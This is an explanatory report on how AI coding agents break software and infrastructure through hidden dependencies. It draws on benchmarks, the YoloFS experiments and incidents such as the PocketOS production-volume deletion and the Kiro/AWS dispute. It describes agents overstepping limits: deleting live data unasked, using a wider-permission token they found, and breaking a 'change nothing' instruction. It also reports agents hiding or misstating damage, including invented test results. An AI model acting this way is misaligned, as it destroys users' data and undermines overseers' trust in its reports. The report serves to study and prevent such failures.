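# How AI agents break software and infrastructure through dependencies they cannot see

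## How a change breaks something its author cannot see

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls programming interfaces, which let one program use another. Software teams use agents to write code and, increasingly, to maintain the servers and databases on which the code runs. Other software depends on those servers, databases and files, so a change that is correct where the agent makes it can break a script that opens the same file or a report that draws on the same database. Engineers caused outages by the same mechanism long before agents existed.

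A *dependency* is a relation in which one component (a program, a file, a database, a setting) needs another to exist or to behave in a certain way. The *dependent*, which some papers call the "consumer", is the component that would break if the one it needs changed. A *hidden dependency* is one that the acting agent cannot find in the code, tools and records it has. Whether a dependency is hidden therefore varies with what the agent can access. An agent with access to one repository (the store for a project's code and its history) may find no trace of a dependency that is obvious to an agent with access to two.

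### What an agent has to go on

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts and checks the result. An agent started in a folder can read the files in it and its subfolders, and files elsewhere with the user's permission. It can run any command the user could run in a terminal. It also has the recent history of changes, a file of standing instructions from the project's owners, and any connected outside services. The model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, which holds the conversation, file contents and command output. When the window fills up, the program condenses older material, and details can be lost.

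The result of a command covers little beyond the command itself. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a shell command returned its output, any errors and an exit status, which is a number indicating success or failure. Text output was ordinarily cut off at 2,000 lines or 51,200 bytes, and oversized output went into a file that the agent could open afterwards. After a deletion, a successful exit status means that the file is gone, but it doesn't show whether a program on another machine was due to open that file on Friday.

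An agent can often change more than it has read about. With a terminal and the right password, it can alter a live database, but nothing in the terminal lists the programs that read from that database. According to Anthropic's guide, the company's snapshots can undo file edits but not actions on databases, APIs or deployments. Work on ordinary files can also cause harm outside the project, as in 42% of the 290 reports of harm by agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

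### Four changes in an online shop

A hypothetical online shop has four programs. The orders service accepts customers' orders and saves them in a database table. Its code and tests are in one repository. A nightly invoice script, in the finance team's repository, reads the day's orders from the database and emails the invoices. On the first of each month, a scheduled job on an old server calculates what the shop owes its courier. A sales dashboard gets its list of the latest sales from the orders service and the data for its revenue chart directly from the database. The agent works in the orders repository and can also change the database, but it has no copy of the other three programs.

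Suppose the task is to delete unused files. The agent finds `rates_de.csv`, a list of courier prices for Germany, searches the repository for that name, gets no match and deletes the file. The tests pass, because the orders service stopped calculating courier prices years ago and no test opens the list. But the job on the old server fetches a fresh copy of the repository before each run and opens one price list per country. When it runs on the first of the month, it stops because the list for Germany is missing.

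Next, customers complain about pages that hang, so the agent lowers the database's time limit for all queries from 60 seconds to 5. The tests run against a dozen made-up orders and finish in milliseconds. But the invoice script checks each of the day's orders against years of payment records, which takes about 20 seconds. That night the database cuts it off, and no invoices go out.

A package upgrade can do damage without causing an error. The agent installs a new version of the package that formats the orders service's replies. The old version happened to list orders newest first. The new one lists them in no particular sequence, and its release notes don't mention the change because nobody had ever promised one. The service's tests still pass because they check that the right orders come back, in any sequence. The dashboard takes the first fifty entries and labels them "latest sales", so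 it still shows a full list, but the list is wrong. Real upgrades make similarly small changes in behaviour. *Update from Hell* (2026), a benchmark of package upgrades, includes a case involving a change in how a package handles numbers.

Last, the agent renames a database column from `total` to `total_with_tax` to end a long-standing confusion. It writes the schema migration (a script that changes a database's structure) and updates every query in the repository, along with the tests. The tests pass because they build a fresh database with the new column name, which the updated code also uses. The invoice script and the dashboard's revenue chart still use the old name.

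The test suite works correctly in all four cases. It runs the orders service's code on data that the suite supplies, and the orders service does work. Each failure is a *silent break*, which is a failure in a dependent that the changed repository's own tests do not detect. "Silent" refers only to those tests. The invoice script, for example, may log errors where the agent will never read them.

The set of components that a particular change actually breaks is its *blast set*. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, define it exactly. Let *x*(*v*) be the working state of component *v* before an action, either "ok" or "broken", and *x*′(*v*) its state afterwards. The blast set of the action is then

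B = { *v* : *x*′(*v*) ≠ *x*(*v*) },

the components whose working state differs before and after. Read strictly, the formula also counts a component that the action repairs, but in a system where everything worked beforehand a difference can only be a breakage.

The column rename shows how a blast set differs from a list of dependents. All three outside programs use the orders table, but the rename breaks only the invoice script and the dashboard, so the blast set is those two. The courier job survives because it reads only order numbers and countries. Su and colleagues also treat the working state as latent, meaning that you can find out whether something works only by running it. In the shop, the courier job breaks as soon as the price list disappears, but nobody can tell for up to a month.

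### Why a dependency stays hidden

Often the author of a change cannot see the code that depends on it because that code is stored elsewhere. The invoice script is in another team's repository, and many companies spread one system over dozens of repositories and cloud accounts, each with its own permissions. A search of one does not cover the others. Agents can miss a repository even when the task requires them to change it. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, has a failure category for runs in which the agent does not identify every repository or change that the task needs.

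The courier job is harder to find than the invoice script because the text `rates_de.csv` appears nowhere in it. The job builds the filename at run time from `rates_`, a country code from the database and `.csv`. An agent with full access to the old server could search for the filename and still get no match.

Programs that build a dependency graph, which records components as nodes and their known dependencies as edges, also miss some dependencies. Su and colleagues imitated these omissions by building simulated systems in which they knew every dependency, then removing some from the graph. They chose the removal rates to reflect real extraction failures but did not measure them, so the rates give only a rough idea of which dependencies are hard to recover.

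| Dependency | Where an extraction program finds it | Share removed in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a shared package | Package lists | 0% |
| Import of a function | Import statements | 5% |
| Reliance on a setting or feature switch | References to the configuration | 10% |
| Receipt of messages from another service | Calls to the messaging system | 30% |
| Call to another service's interface | Places in the code that make the call | 35% |
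| Reading of a database table or column | Queries and schema migrations | 60% |

Package lists have a fixed format that programs parse reliably, but code often refers to a database column through an object's attribute, with no query text to match. The shop's rename breaks this kind of link. Two kinds of breakage in the simulation had no edge to remove. Flipping a feature switch could change behaviour that other services relied on, and shortening a time limit could break a caller that made several calls of its own. Su and colleagues also prove that a forecast based only on an incomplete graph and the proposed change has some error that no amount of training can remove.

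A dependency is also easy to miss if it is rarely used. An engineer who wonders whether anything still uses the price lists might watch the file server for a week. If the week starts on a random day, the engineer has less than a one in four chance of seeing a job that runs every thirty days. For an annual tax export, the chance is about one in fifty.

A change can also break software that relies on behaviour nobody documented. *Software Engineering at Google* describes this problem as Hyrum's law, named after the engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a programming interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody," whatever the written contract promises. The book's example is the hash set, a way of storing items that returns them in an order fixed by internal arithmetic. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, but a library may put the items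 into a reply to another program, whose author may then rely on the order without knowing that it came from a hash set. Some languages now shuffle the order on purpose to discourage this. According to the book, some code uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers, so removing it would break that code.

The shop's "latest sales" list is an example of Hyrum's law, and the invoice script's reliance on a generous time limit is a looser one. Reading the documentation more carefully would not have helped the agent, because the upgrade breaks none of the orders service's documented guarantees.

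Finally, some dependencies are known to people but written down nowhere. Meta (2026) described using agents on a data pipeline with more than 4,100 files in four repositories. The agents often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong. Two configuration modes used different field names for the same operation, and swapping the names gave wrong output with no error. Dozens of values were labeled "deprecated", which normally marks something for removal, but they had to stay permanently because programs needed them to read data in the existing format. An agent told to tidy up would take that label as permission to delete them.

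Meta counted more than fifty such patterns and said that none had been written down before. But it recovered them by having other agents read every file and answer five questions about each module, and the most productive question was about knowledge buried in code comments. Some of the supposedly private knowledge was therefore already in the repositories, scattered across thousands of files.

### Missing facts and unread facts

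A fact is missing if nothing the agent is allowed to read would reveal it, and unread if the agent could have found it through a permitted lookup but did not look. By the definition above, only a missing fact makes a dependency hidden. Both cases do the same harm to the customer who gets no invoice, but they need very different fixes.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the argument for the case where the information is missing. Suppose two shops are identical except that in one of them finance runs an invoice script from a repository the agent can't access. Every lookup the agent is allowed to make returns the same results with the same probabilities in both shops. The agent chooses each step based on the transcript so far, so the probability that it renames the column before asking anyone a question is also the same in both, however capable the agent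 is. If the lookups differ slightly, the two probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance between the transcripts, which is the largest difference between the two shops in the probability of any one event.

A cautionary line in the agent's instructions cannot solve this, because it can only make the agent act less often overall, including in the shop where the rename is harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks in which a request, such as cancelling a named customer's flight, might match one record or two. When the search tool returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, 36 earlier agents acted in 79% of runs, compared with 80% when there was only one record. The three newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, acted in 93% to 100%. Adding a line that limited action to what the user's words authorised made most of the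 earlier agents much more hesitant when there was only one record. But when the second record was hidden, no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 percentage points between one record and two.

When the search still showed one record but reported a count of two, the earlier agents acted in 54% of runs. The newest models acted in none, because they always opened the second record before deciding. The equivalent for the shop would be a database that reported how many outside programs had read the `total` column in the past month. Many lookup tools omit this kind of signal. Zhao and colleagues examined the code of 418 such tools, and among those from agent toolkits and connectors that cap their results, about two in five gave no indication that more records existed.

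Agents often change things without first checking the evidence available to them. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 656 test cases in six fields, including engineering and infrastructure, and recorded what each agent had established before it changed anything. They tested ten combinations of model and surrounding software. In the cases that called for a single action, agents that acted did so before gathering all the required evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of runs, depending on the combination. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time, so the weak step was gathering it.

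Agents sometimes fail even when they have already looked up the fact they need. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 failed runs on each of two benchmarks, all by GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the agent had never fetched the necessary fact in 11 of the failures, and in another 10 it had the fact in its context but acted against it. On a benchmark of household tasks, 8 failures were of the first kind and 20 of the second. One agent, asked to delete a payment card across several apps, removed it from one and assumed that no other app stored it. The samples are small and the model is weak by current standards. The newest models tend to follow up a count, which suggests that this kind of failure is becoming less common where something prompts the lookup.

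The remedy for unread facts is to make the agent look them up. Jiang and colleagues added a second agent that pauses every change, retrieves relevant facts from earlier in the run, and uses read-only lookups to find any that are still missing. Together with instructions to explore early, this raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate on AppWorld's harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%.

A checker of that kind can't help when the fact is missing. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of their cases, and the three combinations they tested still acted in roughly half of the runs they completed. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. The remedy therefore has to come from outside the agent, through wider access, a record of who reads what, a trial run in a copy of the system, or a question to a person. A question helps only if it reaches someone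 who knows the answer. In a customer-service test by Zhao and colleagues, the two newest models went ahead with 14 changes after asking which account was meant, and ten of those changes followed a reply that could not have distinguished the accounts. Similarly, the person who asked for the column rename probably works on the orders team and may not know about the invoice script, which belongs to finance.

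## Damage to files by coding agents: 290 public reports and two experiments

Much of the evidence about agents damaging real files comes from public reports. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 of these reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub, where developers file complaints about a product, 31 on social media, 25 on product forums, 18 on blogs and 11 in a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 coding agents, mainly Claude Code (97), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

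The researchers first read 100 of the reports by hand and defined categories for impact and cause. They then had an agent label all 290, compared its labels with their own on the first 100, and reviewed the output. The collection contains 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The figures on impact cover only the 207 incidents and attacks, and each omits reports that lack the relevant detail.

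The 42% with harm outside the project folder consist of harm to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) and secrets such as passwords (13%). A leaked password is a security problem, but it doesn't stop another program from working, so the share that could involve dependencies is closer to 29%. That 29% still includes personal documents that no program needed.

In 68% of cases where the report showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in permanent loss of some or all of the data, and another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair.

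These figures can't be turned into failure rates, because nobody counted how many times people used the agents. The 97 reports about Claude Code would mean about one per 10,000 sessions if there had been a million sessions, and one per 10 million if there had been a billion. Nobody knows how many failures went unreported, either. The counts also don't show that GitHub's Copilot, with 28 reports, is safer than Claude Code, because the two products may differ in how many people use them, what they let the agent do and where their users complain.

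The collection probably also underrepresents the kind of breakage in the online shop. In 83% of the reports that mentioned when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately. Someone whose scheduled job fails three weeks after an agent's change has little reason to suspect the agent or report it. The study's list of causes doesn't include dependents that the agent didn't know about. The models' most common failing, in 130 of the 290 reports, was an action that didn't match what the user wanted.

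### Files that other programs needed

In a few of the reports, the file was clearly needed for more than the agent's task. In one, Google's Gemini CLI was trying to fix a missing header, a file of declarations that a compiler needs. According to Zhong and colleagues, it removed the entire toolchain, meaning the compiler and the programs that go with it. Their reference list describes the same report as an attempt to delete `/Library/Developer/CommandLineTools`, so it's unclear whether the deletion succeeded.

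On a Mac, that folder can supply the compiler, and often Git, to every project on the machine. Deleting and reinstalling it is common advice for fixing a missing header, so there was some reason to try it. But a project's files don't list the other projects that use the same copy of the compiler.

Another agent, Cline, was installing an MCP server, a connector that gives an agent access to an outside tool or service. Cline keeps the settings for these connectors in a single file. The agent corrupted that file and then deleted it, so the user lost the configuration and access tokens of every connector. The file itself listed the connectors that depended on it, so an agent could have seen them by reading the file before editing it.

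In a third report, an agent overwrote a user's custom model file with the wrong data, and an image-generation workflow that used the file stopped working.

Some files also depend on data stored elsewhere. One agent copied a folder of 110 legal documents and deleted the originals. The files were placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty.

### The 48,000 deleted files

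In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The several news articles about it appear to rely only on that post.

The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of TechRadar's reporting. The damage came when the agent rebuilt a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to different folders elsewhere on the disk. Removing a junction leaves the linked folder untouched, but a program that follows the junction and deletes what it finds will empty that folder, which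 in this case held the live files.

A cleanup script that the agent had written caused the deletion, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com. The incident also destroyed the project's version history. Git keeps that history as ordinary files, normally in a folder inside the project, so deleting the project's contents can delete the history too. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. The agent recognised the damage and apologised, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

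Listing the test folder with the Windows `dir` command would have revealed the junctions that connected it to the live files, because `dir` labels them. In one of the 290 earlier reports, Claude Code made the same mistake. It followed junctions while removing old working copies of a project and deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

Similar reports have appeared since the period the study covered, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* and *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. In the second, the agent mistook the profile directory for a temporary backup.

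### Holding changes back

Zhong and colleagues responded to the reports by building YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system. The agent runs commands as usual, but its changes go into a separate store. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies the file into the store and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS records the deletion and leaves the original on the disk. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been made on the disk, but it cannot commit them itself. The user later reviews a list of files added, modified, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes to the disk or discards them.

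After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot and shows the agent what the command did to files. If the result looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay on record, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake. Snapshots cannot help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files outside the project.

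These protections had little effect on task success or speed. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's attention less than half as often. In a trial modelled on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

The main experiment used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code checker deleted source files, and a packaging command deleted the code it had packaged. In three tasks, the agent could read the responsible script directly. In five others, a build file or a chain of scripts obscured it. In the remaining three, the damage came from a compiled program without source code. The researchers ran Claude Code, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and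 gave it no extra instruction to look for damage.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before going ahead. Copilot, using the same model, also failed 10. Gemini CLI failed nine and could not run the command in the other two. In every task, Codex asked for permission to run the command outside its sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain mistakes. Its request showed the command but not the effects, so the researchers counted its results as neither successes nor failures.

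With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight of the 11 tasks. After the packaging command, it saw that the source folder, the README and the licence were gone. It immediately restored the previous snapshot, then traced the chain of scripts responsible. Unexpected deletions were easy to notice because each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a large project, the same deletion might be one line in a list of hundreds.

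In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source folder to a new place and deleted the original. The agent took this for normal deployment.
- An installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults. The agent judged the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation".
- A program for fixing configuration errors reset two settings files. The agent read both and decided that the changes were the expected fixes.

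A code checker should not delete files, so the agent could tell from the list alone that something was wrong. Installers and configuration tools do change settings, so to judge those changes, the agent needed to know whether anything relied on the old values. YoloFS still held all three changes back, so the user could have rejected them, but the user would have seen the same list of files.

### What a list of changed files leaves out

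The agent in the online shop would have passed this kind of check. YoloFS would have listed one deleted file, `rates_de.csv`, as the agent expected, but not the courier job that needed the file.

Holding back the deletion would not have revealed the courier job either. Until the user commits, programs outside YoloFS keep reading the original file, so there is no failure to serve as a warning. The agent could test other programs from the same machine by running them inside the combined view, but it would have to know which ones to test. The courier job runs on another server, so testing it would require copying more of the system.

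YoloFS also covers only files. Renaming a database column or deleting a cloud database takes effect on a server it does not control. It would have suited the September incident much better, except that it runs only on Linux. Its summary would have shown tens of thousands of deletions from the live project, which would have been hard to mistake for rebuilding a test environment, and the original files would still have been on the disk.

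### Choosing which file to delete

Agents remove the wrong file even when the project contains all the information they need. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 7,427 tasks from 115 real code repositories. It tested three open-source agents (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B, as well as Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models all date from 2025, so current agents may do better. Each file task had 50 runs for every combination of agent and model.

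The simplest task gave the agent the path of one file to delete. None of the nine combinations of open-source agent and model deleted anything else. But the task did not require the agent to check whether other code used the file. None of the benchmark's 11 measures tests whether the remaining code still runs, so an agent could break the project and still get a clean score.

In a harder task, the agent had to find the file itself. The researchers moved a source file from one project into a folder of another and asked the agent to remove the file that didn't belong. The agent could identify it by checking the imports, the lines that load code from other files, because only the misplaced file had imports pointing to files that didn't exist. The researchers found runs in which agents skipped this check and removed the wrong file. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent deleted at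 least one file it should have kept.

| Agent | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 92% | 32% | 70% |
| OpenHands | 66% | 64% | 26% |
| Agno | 48% | 14% | 10% |

Agno's lower figures don't show that it was more careful, because it failed to complete the task in 84% to 90% of runs. Claude Code's results combine all four file tasks, and it deleted a file it should have kept in 12% of those runs. If all the runs with such deletions were on this one task, as nearly all were for the other agents using GPT-5 or Gemini, Claude Code's rate on it would be 48%.

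In two more tasks, the agent had to move a function, either to a new file or to an existing one, and update the files that used it. OpenHands with GPT-5 failed 4% of these moves. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it failed 50% of moves to a new file and 34% of moves to an existing one. These rates are rough, because a language model judged completion and agreed with human reviewers only 72% of the time. A more mechanical comparison showed that in 76% of the moves by OpenHands with GPT-5, the function's code or documentation no longer matched the original, although the task was only to relocate it. Any program that relied on the old behaviour could break, even if it was updated to use the function's new location.

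The benchmark's "File Read" measure flags a run if the agent missed any file on a set list or read any file not on it. An agent that read every dependent and one extra file would therefore get the same mark as an agent that read nothing. For this reason, the measure cannot support Do and colleagues' description of their highest figure, 98.5%, as a rate of misinterpreted dependencies. That figure also comes from tasks in which Agno had to run or test a function, not move or delete files.

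Dependent code may still work after a change even if the agent never opened it. In one run, Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a function after reading two of the five relevant files, missing two modules and a test file. But it updated the import in the function's old file, so code that imported the function from there may have kept working.

Code-Kit, the remedy proposed by Do and colleagues, gives the agent written rules and five narrow tools. A separate model picks the few rules and tools that suit each task. One tool lists the files that refer to a function, and another lists the project files that a given file imports. The other three extract, rewrite or remove a single function without changing the rest of its file. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rate across the 11 measures fell from 12.77% to 6.11% for smolagents and from 18.19% to 12.31% for OpenHands. With a set of written rules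 but no tools, the averages were 13.02% for smolagents and 17.04% for OpenHands.

Wrong deletions were harder to prevent. Across the four file tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Code-Kit reduced them from 17% to 12.5% of runs for OpenHands, but only from 8% to 7% for smolagents, a difference of two runs in 200. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, it reduced them from 17.5% to 8% for smolagents and from 8.5% to 5% for OpenHands.

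The tool that lists imports also covers only direct ones. If file A imports B and B imports C, a query about A returns only B. According to Do and colleagues, agents may treat such a list as complete and look no further, which would help explain why they still missed files they needed to read.

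## Agents deleting live systems: PocketOS and AWS Cost Explorer

A coding agent can delete a cloud database by sending one request to the company that hosts it, and YoloFS can't hold that request back. In the first widely reported case, in July 2025, the programming platform Replit's coding agent deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's live database despite instructions to change nothing.

### The PocketOS deletion

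PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it kept its database on a *volume*, or virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. The most detailed account of what happened is an X post by its founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the one built into Cursor, a code editor, and it ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, PocketOS's copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a "credential mismatch", a problem with login details that Crane doesn't describe further. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched the files for a token to authorise the request and found one in an unrelated file, with far wider permissions than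 Crane had realised. It then sent Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of one volume.

That volume held the live database. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation, which also deleted the volume's backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane, and the newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

The next morning, rental firms no longer had records of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newer firms had no account in the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

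Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane describes a Friday afternoon, one day after Railway's 23 April announcement, which makes it Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing gives the same date. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* notes that Crane published the post that Saturday, so the later date is probably that of the post.

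### Railway's account, and Cursor's silence

Railway confirmed the main steps. In a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's API had treated the request like any other authorised one. According to the post, someone who made the same deletion through Railway's dashboard could have undone it within 48 hours. The API had no such delay until Railway added one that week.

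The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote that the request had deleted them. According to Abdelwahab, the request set off a cascading delete, which also deletes everything belonging to the deleted item, and this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. Crane evidently didn't know about these. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover anything.

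On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware described the recovery as "apparently in full", but PC Gamer described it only as "a more recent backup". A reply on Railway's forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, called it a snapshot. A snapshot holds only what existed when Railway took it, and none of these accounts gives the time. PocketOS may therefore have lost its last few minutes or hours of bookings, but it got back most or all of the missing three months.

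Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time of the recovery. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails against commands that could "alter or destroy production environments", and says they failed. Without an account from Cursor, it's hard to know whether PocketOS had those guardrails switched on, or whether they would have detected a deletion inside an ordinary web request.

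### Two facts the agent did not look up

The agent needed to know what the volume was for. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume's ID. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but somewhat better evidence of what it had looked up, because the model could normally still read its earlier steps.

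The guess was understandable, since Abdelwahab's post describes Railway's environments as separating staging from production "so an action in one doesn't reach into another". But the agent's command contained a volume ID and no environment, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging.

A query would have tested the guess. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes one that returns the details of a "volume instance", meaning a volume in a specific environment. *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer's post on Railway's forum, shows a similar query that returns the ID of the service using each instance, or `null` if there is none. Another customer's post, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, shows that the command `railway volume list` gives the service's name, the folder where the volume is mounted, and the space used. Together, the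 service and its environment would have shown that the volume held the live database.

The agent also needed to know that deleting the volume would delete its backups. To learn this, it had to read the list of caveats at the bottom of one page, Railway's *Backups*, which includes the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane quotes this sentence, so it was already there in April.

The agent could have discovered both dependencies, because it had a terminal and a token that Railway accepted, and the documentation was public. It didn't look up either one. The only important fact missing from the *Backups* page was that Railway kept other copies elsewhere, which would have been reassuring.

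Crane also blames ignored instructions, but the evidence for this is mixed. One rule the agent quoted in its explanation forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a Git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, though its intent obviously did. The agent also quoted a blunt order never to guess, which it admitted breaking. Better compliance would have helped, but a token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent believed, and a 48-hour delay would have made it reversible.

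The missing delay had already affected another customer. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*, asked for help on Railway's forum after deleting the wrong volume with the same command. Two volumes in one database service had conflicted over the same folder, which stopped the database from starting. The customer removed the one with the live data. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

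The lookup that would have saved PocketOS would not have been enough for this customer. Both volumes belonged to the same service and used the same folder, so a query for those details would have returned the same answers for both, without showing which one the service needed. Checking how much space each volume used might have distinguished them, and opening the files would have.

### Backups that depend on the original

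A backup is supposed to survive the loss of the original, but it can't if it depends on the original. Railway's volume backups had this weakness partly by design. They are "copy-on-write" snapshots, which share data with the volume and take up extra space only as the two diverge. They work well for restoring an earlier version of damaged data, but they are not full copies stored in a separate place.

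Such deletions often destroy the means of recovery along with the data. The developer who lost 48,218 files in September 2026 also lost the project's Git history, and the DataTalks.Club deletion, which involved Terraform, removed automated backups as well as the database.

A later guide, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, states the limits more plainly than the old list of caveats. It says that only "offsite logical dumps" survive if someone deletes the volume or the whole project. A logical dump is an export of the database to an ordinary file, which the customer can keep anywhere. The guide suggests making one every night and uploading it to a storage bucket. But its worked example creates the bucket inside the same Railway project, so deleting the project could delete the dumps too. A bucket with another company, under a password the agent can't reach, would be safer. The guide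 allows an outside bucket but doesn't require one.

The guide also recommends a restore drill, in which the customer loads a dump into a scratch database, compares its row count with the live database's, and records how long the restore took and how old the dump was. If PocketOS had run a drill that excluded the snapshots on the volume, it would have found the three-month-old copy before needing it.

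A Swedish television production had a backup failure in October 2026, though probably not because of an agent. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted all of it. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised that first report, which relied on unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an agent.

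TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed human error. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that the early wording denied only an agent "that acted independently", which left room for some AI involvement. Five days after the first report, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) said that TV4's investigation had found no AI involved. That account is better supported, although TV4 has an interest in the matter and the original sources may have known something TV4 didn't.

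The season could have been recovered if the backup had worked. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again, but the premiere moved from November to 2027. Lindqvist said only that the backup had failed. It may have stopped running months earlier, or it may have been a mirror, which copies deletions along with everything else. Only a mirror would have depended on the original the way Railway's backup did. The incident is a good reason to test backups, but it isn't evidence about what agents overlook.

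### The Cost Explorer dispute

Cost Explorer shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times story based on four people familiar with the matter, reports that Cost Explorer was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and it decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't required a second person's approval, which they normally would.

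Amazon published a rebuttal the same day. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In the rebuttal, Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

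These accounts conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Amazon says misconfigured access made the change possible, but that doesn't explain who or what decided to make it. The newspaper's sources say Kiro chose to delete the environment, and Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted it. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, so it doesn't directly contradict the reported 13 hours.

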